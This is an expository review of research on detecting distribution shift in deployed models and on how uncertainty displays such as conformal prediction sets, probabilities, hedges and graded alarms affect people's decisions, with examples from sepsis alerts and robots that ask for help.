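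The other is that bets lose money while nothing is changing. In the simple example above, 200 uneventful cases, half of them with low p-values, would reduce the stake to less than a trillionth of its starting value. Liu, Prinster and Orabona divide the initial stake among many possible starting times and hold back each share until its time comes, so the share that starts just after the shift has lost nothing. The delay before an alarm then grows only with the logarithm of the uneventful period's length. After 4,000 to 8,000 uneventful cases, their method detected shifts two to five times faster than earlier martingales.

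Monitors of this kind can also work on text. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes one that learns from the incoming text which kind of change to bet on. On three collections, including records from an AI system that writes clinical notes, it detected shifts faster than monitors told in advance what to look for. Its guarantee is weaker than Ville's because it limits only how often false alarms occur on average, and that limit is approximate unless the calibration set is large.

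### Harmless and harmful shifts

A standard martingale tests whether anything has changed, so it also raises alarms about harmless shifts. Prinster and colleagues reduce these alarms by running two monitors. The first scores only the inputs, and the second uses outcomes. When the first detects a change, the second begins to reweight the calibration cases to match the new inputs, as in the earlier section on coverage. If the reweighting works, the second monitor's p-values stay uniform and it raises no alarm.

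| Input monitor | Outcome monitor | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Change detected | No alarm | The inputs changed, but reweighting corrects for it |
| Change detected | Alarm | The inputs changed too much for reweighting |
| No change detected | Alarm | The same inputs now lead to different outcomes |

The diagnosis can be wrong if both kinds of shift happen together, because the result would look like the middle row.

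In one test using a survey of medical spending, the researchers changed the mix of people after 500 cases. The shift was harmless because the prediction intervals still covered at least 90% of outcomes. A standard martingale still raised an alarm, but the reweighted one did not, and its intervals became narrower.

The reweighted martingale took an average of 116 cases to detect harmful concept shifts in the survey data. A method that tracks how often the intervals miss took 537 at the same false-alarm limit. The standard martingale took 115, so reweighting prevented needless alarms with almost no delay in detection. But the outcome of each case must be known before it counts, so a clinic that waits weeks for biopsy results would treat many more than 116 patients before the alarm.

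#### Measuring harm with a few labels

The most direct definition of a harmful shift is a rise in the model's average loss beyond a limit that the operator has set. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, estimate that rise from a few true labels and many labels supplied by another model. In its simplest form, the estimate is

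loss on new cases, using model-supplied labels + (loss on checked cases, using true labels − loss on the same checked cases, using model-supplied labels).

Suppose a second model labels 1,000 new pictures, and a classifier disagrees with 8% of those labels. Doctors confirm the diagnosis for another 50 pictures. On those 50, the classifier disagrees with the doctors 12% of the time but with the second model only 6% of the time. The classifier's estimated error rate is 8% + (12% − 6%) = 14%.

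The correction removes the second model's bias on average, so the false-alarm guarantee does not depend on that model being accurate. According to Zhang and colleagues, monitors that use no true labels can offer such a guarantee only by assuming that the deployed model is well calibrated, which is hard to check. To allow for chance, their program raises an alarm only when a lower confidence bound on the new loss exceeds an upper bound on the original loss by more than the tolerated amount.

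The method averages the loss over the whole period since deployment, which can delay a warning about a late shift. If a model's error rate is 5% for 1,000 days and then jumps to 20%, the average takes another 500 days to reach 10%. An operator could restart the average every few months, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

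## Do people decide better when shown uncertainty?

A timely warning doesn't help a patient if the doctor would have acted the same way without it. In 2025, Hullman and colleagues noted that it was still unclear how prediction sets change people's decisions compared with other ways of showing uncertainty. Experiments give partial answers, but most used lay volunteers rather than trained operators.

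### Sets compared with lists of fixed length

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial that tested whether people benefit from sets whose length varies with the model's uncertainty. Each of 450 people did one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, naming the emotion in a Reddit comment, or saying what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence refers to.

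A third of the participants got no help, a third always saw the model's three most likely labels, and a third saw a conformal set. Both kinds of list had about the same coverage. The last three columns of the table each compare two groups' accuracy using Cohen's d, the difference between their averages divided by the typical spread within a group. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

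| Task | Average labels in conformal set | Three labels vs no help | Conformal set vs no help | Conformal set vs three labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (20 possible labels) | 1.68 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions (10 labels) | 2.49 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names (10 labels) | 1.82 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Only the 0.3 could easily be due to chance. On emotions, conformal sets beat fixed lists by about four percentage points, 59.1% to 55.4%.

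Much of the benefit came from sets with a single label. When the researchers repeated the emotion task with sets that averaged 2.77 labels instead of 2.49, accuracy fell to 56.9%. People were about as accurate as before at each set size, but they saw fewer single-label sets. People were clearly faster with the sets only on the name task.

The trial does not show that seeing a set helps people more than seeing the model's top answer, because no group saw that answer alone. People shown sets would have been more accurate on emotions if they had copied the model's top answer, which was right 67% of the time. The same was true of names. On objects, people were more accurate than the model even without help, and sets improved their accuracy further. The trial also cannot show whether a set or a probability is the better signal, because the researchers did not show people the model's probabilities.

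For some objects, such as bandages and batteries, the model was so poor that people with sets did worse than people without help. For others, such as backpacks and candles, people with sets did better than both the model and people without help.

### Easy, hard and unfamiliar images

In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) gave people a much longer list of possible answers. Each of 599 participants labelled 16 photographs, choosing from 1,000 labels. They saw either no prediction, the model's top answer, its ten likeliest answers, or a conformal set. The top answer and the list of ten came with the model's scores. The researchers made 12 of the 16 photographs unfamiliar to the model by blurring them heavily or adding artificial snow or frost.

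The researchers called an image easy or hard according to how well the model did on it. The table gives participants' accuracy.

| Photographs | Average labels in set | Top answer | Ten likeliest answers | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, hard, shorter sets | 8 | 56% | 65% | 74% |
| Altered, easy | 5 or 28 | 90% | 86% | 80% |
| Altered, hard, shorter sets | 30 | 17% | 36% | 45% |
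| Altered, hard, longer sets | 91 | 41% | 30% | 51% |

On the easy images, the model's top answer was always right, so extra labels could only distract people. On hard familiar images, short sets seemed to help, although their advantage over showing ten answers could be due to chance. With sets of about 52 labels, accuracy on such images fell to 53%. When participants with sets mislabelled a familiar image, they had overlooked the right label in the set 60% of the time.

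Unaided participants got 24% of the images in the third row right, so a set of about 30 labels nearly doubled their accuracy. On the images in the last row, they got 52% right without help and 51% with a set. Those images were so hard for the model that its sets had 91 labels, but people found them easier than the images with sets of about 30. The model's ten most likely answers included the correct label for only two of the ten images in the last row, and showing people those answers lowered their accuracy to 30%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may be better to show no prediction in such cases.

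The coverage guarantee did not apply to the hard altered images, but the sets still contained the right label for about 90% of them because the sets grew larger. The researchers did not test a shift that causes coverage to fall. Such a shift could make people worse off if they have learned to trust the sets.

Set length probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. The conformal sets in Cresswell's trial averaged at most 2.5 labels, few enough to weigh at a glance. That trial also compared them with weaker alternatives, because its lists of three came without scores. In Zhang's experiment, getting any prediction mattered far more than its format. Accuracy averaged over all 16 images was 41% without predictions, 63% with the top answer, 64% with ten answers and 66% with sets.

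Both teams recruited volunteers through Prolific, an online platform. A dermatologist already knows the possible diagnoses and can feel the lesion or ask about its history. A shortlist may therefore help a dermatologist less than it helps a volunteer, and restricting the doctor to it may do more harm.

### Requiring people to choose from the set

Designers disagree about whether people should be allowed to pick an answer outside the prediction set. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) tested both rules with 2,751 Prolific volunteers, who gave 194,407 answers about 1,200 distorted photographs in 16 categories. The strict rule limited people to the set, while the lenient rule also let them pick "Other" and name any category.

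Without help, people were right 76% of the time, and the classifier was right 85% of the time. The strict rule gave higher accuracy than the lenient one at every competitive error rate. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues later analysed part of these data in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?* (2026). They found that people were right about 77% of the time without help and 85% of the time with sets built for 95% coverage, which brought them roughly up to the classifier's level.

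*Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) explains why the lenient rule, which let people answer outside the set, produced poorer results. There were few cases in which people gave the right answer when the set omitted it, and more in which they gave a wrong answer although the set contained the right one. Some of those people might have picked a wrong label from within the set anyway, so this comparison overstates the harm of letting people leave the set. The direct test of the two rules still favours the strict one for these volunteers and images.

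Requiring doctors to choose a diagnosis from the prediction set can raise average accuracy and still harm individual patients. If the set omits melanoma, a doctor who would have recognised it cannot diagnose it. Suppose sets omit the correct diagnosis for 5% of patients, and the doctor alone would have been right about 60% of those. The rule then causes a wrong diagnosis for 3% of patients. If it also corrects the doctor's diagnosis for another 8%, overall accuracy still rises by five percentage points.

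Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, use conformal risk control to keep counterfactual harm below a rate the user chooses. Using people's answers from two earlier experiments, they found a trade-off between limiting this harm and raising accuracy.

#### The best set for a particular person

A conformal set adds labels in order of probability, which ignores what the person can tell apart. De Toni and colleagues give an example that fits three diagnoses, A, B and C, with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. The doctor never confuses B with C but mistakes either of them for A 40% of the time. If the truth is A, the doctor guesses at random among the listed diagnoses. With all three listed, the doctor's accuracy is

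0.40 × 1/3 + 0.35 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 49%.

If the list contains only B and C, the doctor recognises every case of both and is right 60% of the time. A conformal set can't be {B, C}, because A is the most likely diagnosis and is always added first. The best conformal set here lists all three.

De Toni and colleagues prove that finding the best set is NP-hard, so a fast method that works in every case is unlikely to exist. They instead build a set one label at a time, always adding the label that most improves the person's estimated accuracy. In simulations based partly on real people's answers, these sets led to higher accuracy than conformal sets.

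The gain in the example comes from giving up on A entirely. No clinic would accept that if A were melanoma, so a developer would have to weight each mistake by its harm instead of maximising accuracy.

### Unequal gains between groups

The section on coverage described using separate thresholds to guarantee each group of patients the same coverage. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2025) found in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* that this apparently fair correction can make people's decisions less fair.

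Six hundred Prolific volunteers guessed occupations from photographs of people of different ages or from men's and women's biographies, or identified emotions in male and female voices. Some worked without help. Others saw prediction sets calibrated with one common threshold, sets with a separate threshold for each age group or sex, or non-conformal sets with a fixed average size instead of fixed coverage.

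The researchers measured how much each kind of set raised the odds of a correct answer. For example, raising the odds by 34% would take accuracy from 50% to about 57%. The "ratio of benefits" in the table is the effect on the odds for the group that gained most divided by the effect for the group that gained least, so 1 means equal benefit.

| Task | Threshold | Coverage gap between groups | Gap in average set size | Ratio of benefits |
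|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Common | 11.4 points | 0.75 labels | 1.26 |
| Photographs | Separate | 2.6 points | 3.16 labels | 1.51 |
| Biographies | Common | 2.7 points | 0.03 labels | 1.12 |
| Biographies | Separate | 0.0 points | 0.43 labels | 1.33 |
| Voices | Common | 3.9 points | 0.07 labels | 1.01 |
| Voices | Separate | 0.6 points | 0.71 labels | 1.28 |

Separate thresholds nearly removed the coverage gap on all three tasks, but the benefits became less equal on each. They raised the odds of a correct answer by 37% on photographs of younger people. On photographs of older people, the odds fell by 9%, though this could be due to chance.

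The paradox arises because separate thresholds for each group equalise coverage by lengthening the harder group's sets and shortening the easier group's. People do best with short sets, so the extra help goes to the easier group, which the model already worked well for.

Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalizing average set size across groups instead. Their evidence is a correlation between unequal set sizes and unequal benefits, because they did not show participants sets designed to be equal in size across groups. The non-conformal sets on biographies were an exception to this correlation. Their average size differed by only 0.01 labels between men and women, yet the ratio of benefits was 1.34, as unequal as with separate thresholds.

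Equal set sizes would also leave the harder group with lower coverage. A clinic that uses the sets to rule out melanoma may find lower coverage worse than large sets, because a doctor can still reach the right diagnosis from a large set but may never reconsider one that a set leaves out.

### Learning when to show help

If a set helps on some cases and hinders on others, a program could show it only where it helps. Giacchetta and colleagues define the value of showing help on case x as

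value(x) = people's error rate without help − their error rate with help.

If 30% of people misjudge a picture without help and 20% misjudge it with help, the value of help is 10 percentage points. If the rates are 10% and 15%, the value is −5 points and the program should not show help. When it may show help on only a fixed share of cases, it does best by choosing those with the largest positive values.

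No one can judge the same case for the first time both with and without help, so the program learns from different people, some who judged the cases with help and others who judged the same cases without it. It estimates the probability of each label and how often people miss that label with and without help, then combines these estimates to predict the error rate in each condition.

The researchers first tested the policy on recorded decisions. When people tried to spot fraudulent emails, seeing a model's prediction lowered their accuracy from about 79% to 76%. The learned policy reached about 81% when allowed to show help on up to 30% of emails. On the distorted photographs, it reached 86%, slightly above the 85% from showing a set every time.

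Showing help whenever the classifier was unsure did worse, and on emails it never beat showing no help. Uncertainty measures how hard a case is for the classifier, but it is a weak indicator of whether help will improve a person's decision. The classifier's help can be poor on the cases where it is unsure, as happened with the 91-label sets.

The researchers then ran two new studies with 545 participants, who each judged 20 emails or photographs and could receive help on at most 6 or 14 of them. Either the program decided when to show help or the participants asked for it. On photographs, participants were right 80% of the time when the program controlled the help and 77% when they did (p = 0.025). On emails, the figures were 82% and 83%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

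Participants followed 85% of the program's unrequested verdicts on emails and 96% of those they had requested. This difference may reflect a preference for requested advice, but people also tend to ask for advice when they are unsure and ready to follow it. If participants had adopted every verdict they saw, their accuracy would have been 85% instead of 82%. The studies had no group that saw help on every item, so the three-point gain on photographs is only relative to help that participants requested themselves.

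### Probabilities and explanations

A calibrated probability can be worth more than a set to an ideal user, as an earlier section showed, but only an experiment can show whether ordinary people benefit from it. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared several formats on visual puzzles and on logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. They chose the items so that the AI was right on 60% of them. Accuracy then has two parts:

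accuracy = 0.6 × (share of correct AI answers followed) + 0.4 × (share of AI errors corrected).

Each row of the table describes 20 participants.

| Task | Shown with the AI's answer | Correct answers followed | Errors corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Probability of each option | 76% | 38% | 61% |
| Puzzles | AI-written explanation | 84% | 16% | 57% |
| LSAT | Nothing | 63% | 28% | 49% |
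| LSAT | Probability of each option | 55% | 35% | 47% |
| LSAT | Expert's explanation | 68% | 36% | 56% |
| LSAT | AI-written explanation | 89% | 48% | 73% |

On the puzzles, people who saw probabilities corrected the most AI errors, but the differences between formats were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). Accuracy did not differ reliably between formats, though in all of them it was higher than the 25% people achieved without AI. The explanations and the probabilities came from different models, so the two groups faced different AI mistakes.

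On the LSAT questions, people did no better when shown probabilities than when shown only the AI's answer. They did best by a wide margin with AI-written explanations, the only format with which they beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%. A reader can check an explanation step by step to find where the reasoning fails, while a probability of 70% shows only that the answer might be wrong.

In an earlier puzzle study, Cohen and colleagues showed 27 people the AI's answer and then an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after the answer and did not change reliably after the explanation. Confidence rose only after the explanation.

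The researchers also calculated how accurate the answers would have been if a program had used the puzzle probabilities to accept the AI's answer when the two most likely options had very different probabilities, and to keep the participant's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have been 70%, compared with 61% when people read the probabilities themselves. They made this calculation afterward on the same responses, so a new test might show a smaller gain.

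Even well-understood probabilities can't help much when the person and the model do poorly on the same cases. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy in which people rightly followed high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones. Their decisions did not improve, because they also did poorly on the cases where the AI had low confidence.

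The result was more favourable in a study of weather forecasts. In Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc's *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (2012), participants played the manager of a road-maintenance company and decided whether to pay for salt or risk a penalty for icy roads. Those who saw numerical uncertainty with the forecast temperature made better decisions overall and trusted the forecast more. The task suits probabilities because the manager only has to weigh the chance of ice against two known costs, whereas a person facing a logic question still has to find the answer.

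### Verbal hedges

Many AI systems express uncertainty in words, such as "I'm not certain this is the right one". Poelitz and colleagues tested such hedges with 210 Prolific volunteers in Britain. The volunteers read recorded conversations in which a person tells GPT-4.1 which puzzle piece to place, then said whether they would accept the AI's choice, undo it, ask about it or give a clearer instruction.

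Only 36% of the recorded placements were right. The last column of the table, calculated using that rate, shows how often participants would have decided correctly, by accepting a correct placement or questioning a wrong one.

| What participants saw | Accepted correct pieces | Accepted wrong pieces | Right call overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's original message | 79% | 78% | 43% |
| Message plus a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 56% |
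| Description plus hedges on about half of the wrong pieces | 74% | 36% | 67% |
| Description plus hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 54% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% | 68% |

With the original message, participants accepted wrong pieces as readily as correct ones. Describing the piece helped considerably because participants could compare the description with the instruction. Well-placed hedges brought their decisions close to those of people who could see the board.

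The researchers used the true answers to decide where to put the hedges, so no deployed system could place them as well. When the researchers instead placed the hedges according to the AI's own uncertainty, participants did slightly worse than with the description alone. The hedges made participants reject 18 percentage points more of the correct pieces but only 7 points more of the wrong ones.

The signal behind those hedges had an AUROC of 0.5 on the study's placements, no better than guessing. People responded to the hedges as intended, so the problem was the signal. A stronger signal might come closer to the 67%, but in separate tests on GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, the same kind of signal was also weak at identifying wrong placements.

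The participants judged recordings, so their choices had no effect on the conversation. In live use, someone who questions a correct piece loses a little time, but a doctor who questions a correct diagnosis may order a biopsy.

### Showing people that models disagree

In three experiments from 2026, people saw the disagreement itself. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants made predictions, including about recidivism and dating, before and after seeing advice from several AIs. When a panel of three agreed, people moved towards its answer more often. This improved accuracy on the recidivism and dating tasks, but the study also warns of pressure to conform to a mistaken consensus. When the panel was split, people relied less on the majority, but their decisions did not consistently improve.

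*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found a similar pattern in teams that answered questions with help from several AIs. When the AIs agreed, teams switched to their answer more readily and were more accurate. When the AIs disagreed, teams more often failed to use help that would have corrected them. The difference in accuracy does not measure the display's effect, because AIs tend to agree on easier questions.

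*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested this more directly by giving participants advice from an AI that draws on more than one kind of data, and showing some of them what the AI concluded from each kind separately. People followed the advice more when those conclusions matched, but seeing them conflict did not change people's decisions, even though the conflict gave information about where the AI was wrong.

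The study offers two possible explanations. The interface showed the conflict without explaining what it meant, so participants may not have known how to use it. One of the two kinds of data also tended to favour one verdict across cases, so participants may not have thought it important when it disagreed with the other. The second problem would arise in a clinic if one of five classifiers labelled nearly every mole suspicious, because doctors would soon discount that classifier when it disagreed with the rest.

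## Alarms, deferral and what to tell the operator

An operator who oversees hundreds of cases cannot study each case's uncertainty signal, so many systems raise an alarm only when the signal is strong. How useful those alarms are depends on how rare failures are. Suppose a model handles 1,000 cases and fails on 20. A monitor that catches 80% of the failures and wrongly flags 10% of the successes raises 114 alarms, of which 16 are real. A stricter monitor that catches 50% of the failures and wrongly flags 1% of the successes raises about 20 alarms, and half of them are real.

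If a share π of cases fail, and the monitor flags a share s of the failures and a share f of the successes, then

share of alarms that are real = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

The share of a monitor's alarms that are real can therefore vary greatly with the failure rate. If 200 of the 1,000 cases failed, the first monitor would raise 240 alarms, and two thirds of them would be real.

The first monitor has the higher balanced accuracy, 0.85 against 0.745, but a manager might still prefer the second. If each alarm takes 15 minutes to check, the first monitor requires more than 28 hours of staff time and misses four failures, while the second requires five hours and misses ten. The first monitor therefore requires almost four more hours of checking for each extra failure it catches.

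### Setting a threshold

With calibrated probabilities, a developer can derive the alarm threshold from the costs. Let M be the harm of a failure that nobody catches, h the share of that harm that a check prevents, r the cost of the reviewer's time, and F any further harm from a false alarm, such as a needless treatment. An alarm is worth raising when the probability of failure p satisfies p × h × M > r + (1 − p) × F, or

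p > (r + F) / (hM + F).

If M is 100, r and F are both 1, and a check prevents 80% of the harm, the threshold is 2/81, or about 2.5%. If tired reviewers prevented only 40% of the harm, it would rise to 2/41, or about 4.9%.

Without calibrated probabilities, the developer can try each threshold on labelled past cases and keep the one with the lowest total cost. If staff can check only a limited number of alarms, the developer can set the threshold by quota instead, as in the first section.

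### How people respond to false alarms

People tend to ignore some alarms when many are false. In a laboratory experiment described in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), about nine in ten participants matched their response rate roughly to the share of alarms that were real. An operator who did this with the first monitor, and could not tell real alarms from false ones, would answer one alarm in seven and catch about two of the 20 failures. With the stricter monitor, the same operator would answer half the alarms and catch five failures.

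A graded alarm shows how likely the problem is. In *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988), Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested these alarms, using colours or spoken words, on participants who were also doing a tracking task. The alarms could help people divide their attention between the two tasks without necessarily adding to their mental load.

Some medical systems already use graded alerts. *Accurate prediction of sepsis from pediatric emergency department to PICU* describes a three-level sepsis alert for children, with levels set at scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 and a separate response protocol for each. The tests used past records, so they measure how well the alerts match diagnoses but not how staff would respond to each level.

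### Ways to act on a signal

| Response | What happens | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Show the signal on every case | The operator weighs it each time | It takes attention even when nothing is wrong |
| Raise an alarm above a threshold | The operator checks the flagged cases | The operator may take silence as reassurance |
| Defer the case | A person decides instead of the model | It takes staff time and helps only if the person does better |
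| Fall back | The program switches to a safer or more thorough method | Someone has to build and test the alternative |
| Penalise uncertain plans | The program prefers plans whose results the models agree on | It fails when the models agree and are wrong |

Showing the signal every time suits an operator with few cases and time to think, although the benefit varied with the format and the task in the previous section's experiments. Programs can respond to the signal without anyone's attention. For example, an agent's program can restart a run that ended with low confidence, as described earlier.

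A planning program can include uncertainty in the score it gives each plan:

score = predicted value − λ × disagreement.

Suppose a fast way to move a block has a predicted value of 10 and a disagreement of 4, while a slow way has a predicted value of 8 and a disagreement of 1. With λ = 1, the scores are 6 and 7, so the program chooses the slow way. With λ = 0.5, they are 8 and 7.5, so it chooses the fast way. The penalty is useful only if disagreement tends to rise when predictions get worse. In Khan and Šiljak's test, disagreement decreased when the floor was slippery, so a penalty based on it would have weakened just as the predictions got worse.

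### A sepsis alert in two emergency departments

*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a neural network that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from vital signs, laboratory results and other hospital records. COMPOSER uses conformal methods to set aside unfamiliar patients rather than to produce a list of diagnoses. It first compares a patient's data with stored examples of patients with and without sepsis. If the data do not fit these examples well enough, it labels the case "indeterminate" instead of making a prediction.

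COMPOSER set aside about 20% of the predictions for patients without sepsis and 8% of those for patients with it, on records from two American healthcare systems. At a hospital that had supplied no training data, it raised 78% fewer false alarms than an ordinary neural network in the emergency department and 85% fewer in intensive care.

However, the share of intensive-care alarms that were real barely rose, from 23.0% to 24.3%. If the number of real alarms had stayed the same, such a large drop in false alarms would have increased that share to about two thirds. Either COMPOSER also raised fewer real alarms, or the two measures count alarms differently. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the conformal filter, because COMPOSER handles missing data differently from the ordinary network.

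Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, studied what happened after two San Diego emergency departments introduced COMPOSER in December 2022. When a nurse opened the chart of a patient at risk, an alert showed the model's main reasons. The nurse could answer that no infection was suspected, that treatment was already under way, or that they would notify a doctor immediately.

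The study compared 1,152 sepsis patients from the five months after the launch with 5,065 from the two years before it. A statistical model used earlier trends, the season and patients' characteristics to estimate how many would have died without the alert. In-hospital mortality was 9.5%, compared with an expected 11.4% (95% interval 9.8% to 13.0%), or 22 fewer deaths. After the launch, 53.4% of patients received the full recommended treatment, compared with an expected 48.4%.

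This is encouraging evidence from real patient care, but it does not prove that the alert saved those lives. Mortality before the launch was 10.3%, so more than half of the estimated improvement comes from the model's prediction that mortality would otherwise have risen. The study was not randomised, and both departments started at the same time, so there was no comparison group. The fall in mortality was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals. Boussina and colleagues did not measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as needless antibiotics. Because the departments introduced the whole system at once, the study cannot show how much the conformal filter contributed.

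The nurses left just 5.9% of alerts unanswered and chose to notify a doctor for more than half, even though only about a fifth of emergency-department alarms had been real in earlier tests at the same threshold. Each nurse received an average of 1.65 alerts a month, and people may tolerate a high share of false alarms when alarms are this infrequent. The hospital had also prepared for six months, with staff training and a silent trial in which doctors reviewed the model's output.

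Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it is not obvious how staff should treat patients with an indeterminate result differently from those with a low risk score. They suggest separating indeterminate cases by cause, so that staff could, for instance, order more laboratory tests when data are missing.

*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a later version of COMPOSER that uses a language-model tool to assess patients whose scores fall in an uncertain range. The tool covers 19 conditions, including illnesses that resemble sepsis.

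### Robots that ask for help

A robot can defer a decision by asking a question. *Robots That Ask For Help*, by Ren, Dixit and colleagues, presents KnowNo, in which a language model proposes possible next steps and a conformal set keeps the plausible ones. The robot acts if one option remains and asks for help if several do. Suppose someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter. The model scores the plastic bowl at 0.44, the metal one at 0.41, and every other option below 0.1. With a cut-off of 0.21, both bowls stay in the set, so the robot asks which one to use.

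With 90% coverage, the robot chooses correctly in at least 90% of scenarios, provided new scenarios resemble the calibration ones and the person answers correctly. For a task with several steps, the developer calibrates on the lowest score among its correct steps, so the guarantee covers the whole task. In the researchers' experiments, KnowNo needed 10% to 15% less help than other methods to reach the same success rate.

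The guarantee includes the cases in which a person helps, so the robot may fail more than 10% of the time when it acts alone, just as an abstaining program can have a higher error rate on the questions it answers. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) points out that conformal calibration can compensate for poor scores only by enlarging the sets, which makes the robot ask for help too often.

The size of a set also does not reflect how serious a mistake would be. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) starts instead from a table of losses for each type of instruction and each response. An instruction may be clear, ambiguous, impossible for the robot, or unsafe, and the robot can carry it out, ask about it, or refuse.

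| Action | Clear | Ambiguous | Impossible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the instruction is either clear, with probability p, or unsafe. The expected loss is 20(1 − p) for carrying it out, p + 2(1 − p) for asking, and 4p for refusing. The robot should therefore act if p is above 18/19, or about 95%, refuse if p is below 40%, and ask in between. If the instruction is instead either clear or ambiguous, the robot should act if p is above 83% and otherwise ask. An operator who wants a more cautious robot can change the losses without retraining anything.

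Derner fitted the method on 432 household instructions and tested it unchanged on new ones, using three small language models, each with and without a short reasoning step. On household instructions, the average loss was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for two kinds of prompt and an unguarded agent, none of which had labelled examples to learn from. In two unfamiliar robot settings, the method was clearly better in 9 of 18 comparisons and never clearly worse. It carried out none of the 142 unsafe test instructions, though a true rate of about 2% would still be compatible with that result, by the formula in the section on coverage. The tests covered decisions about written instructions, with no physical robot.

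The study also found a weakness in using repeated answers as the only signal. CATWAY asks the model ten times which kind of instruction it has received. Even when all ten answers are "clear", the other three kinds keep some probability, and calibration determines how much. If each has a probability above about 3.6%, the expected loss from acting is higher than from asking, so the robot questions every clear instruction. With the answers alone, this happened in two of the six model configurations. CATWAY avoids it by combining the answers with the model's ratings of ambiguity, infeasibility and risk, which takes eleven model calls per decision in total.

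### Learning when to defer

Deferring cases to a person helps only if the person does better on them than the model. Suppose the model would be wrong on 30 of 100 deferred cases. If a doctor would be wrong on 20 of them, deferral results in ten fewer errors and requires 100 reviews. If the doctor would be wrong on 35, it results in five more errors.

*DEGRE* (Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues) trains a small network to predict when an ensemble of image classifiers is wrong. The network's inputs are the top label's average probability and the entropy of the averaged prediction, and it learns from labelled images held back from training. The developer sets targets for accuracy (here 99%) and the share of cases to defer (here 5%), and the program looks for the threshold that best balances accuracy, deferral and calibration.

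In tests on twelve collections of medical images, DEGRE's error rate among accepted cases, averaged over every possible deferral rate, was 68% lower than that of a standard rule based on the ensemble's confidence. Some of the tests were small. On one set of head scans, the standard rule deferred 16.7% of cases and was right on 92.0% of the rest, while DEGRE deferred 6.7% and was right on 92.9%. Those percentages correspond to 30 scans, with two errors among the accepted scans under either rule.

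The results support learning a deferral rule from past errors, but they are weak evidence that disagreement is a useful signal. Nguyen Hong and colleagues use "disagreement" for the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction, which also rises when all members give the same uncertain prediction. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, such as whether a scan shows a haemorrhage, that entropy adds no information because it can be calculated from the top probability in the average. Like other ensemble signals, the rule misses errors that all members make with high confidence.

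### What the message should contain

An operator who receives a warning needs to know what is uncertain, how often such warnings have been right, which cases that rate comes from, and what to do next. The evidence for these items varies in strength, and none of it comes from a trial of all four together.

The clearest evidence is about whether people can tell what is uncertain. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave 16 nurses and shift planners a chart that forecast patients' care needs and staff absences, with a shaded band showing the uncertainty. On a scale where 1 is perfect, participants scored 0.94 at finding days that needed action, but only 0.38 at finding the days with the least uncertainty about care needs and 0.31 at finding those with the most uncertainty about absences. Many looked at the band's height instead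 of its width, even though a note explained how to read it.

A sentence such as "the number of absences on Tuesday is hard to predict" would avoid that mistake. Participants also wanted to know why some days were more uncertain than others. Their average confidence in their decisions fell from 5.0 to 3.9 out of 7 when the band appeared. Confidence had no clear relation to performance, so the drop does not show that their decisions got worse.

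The best argument for reporting a track record is that a warning that is right one time in seven calls for a different response from one that is right half the time. There is little direct evidence that reporting one helps. When Rollwagen and colleagues added a comparison of past forecasts with outcomes, participants found 75% of the days with the most uncertain absences, up from 44%. But they did no better on the other question about uncertainty, and they always saw this version last, so practice could explain the improvement.

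A model's track record from elsewhere can mislead. Boussina and colleagues cite researchers at the University of Michigan, who found that a widely used commercial sepsis score performed substantially worse at their hospital than its developer had reported. The message should give the place, the period and the number of cases behind the rate. Three correct warnings out of 20 and 150 out of 1,000 are both 15%, but the second estimate is much more reliable.

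One planner asked, "What do I do with the uncertainty?" Another planner's answer was to schedule extra staff when absences were hard to predict. Rollwagen and colleagues recommend putting such advice in the display.

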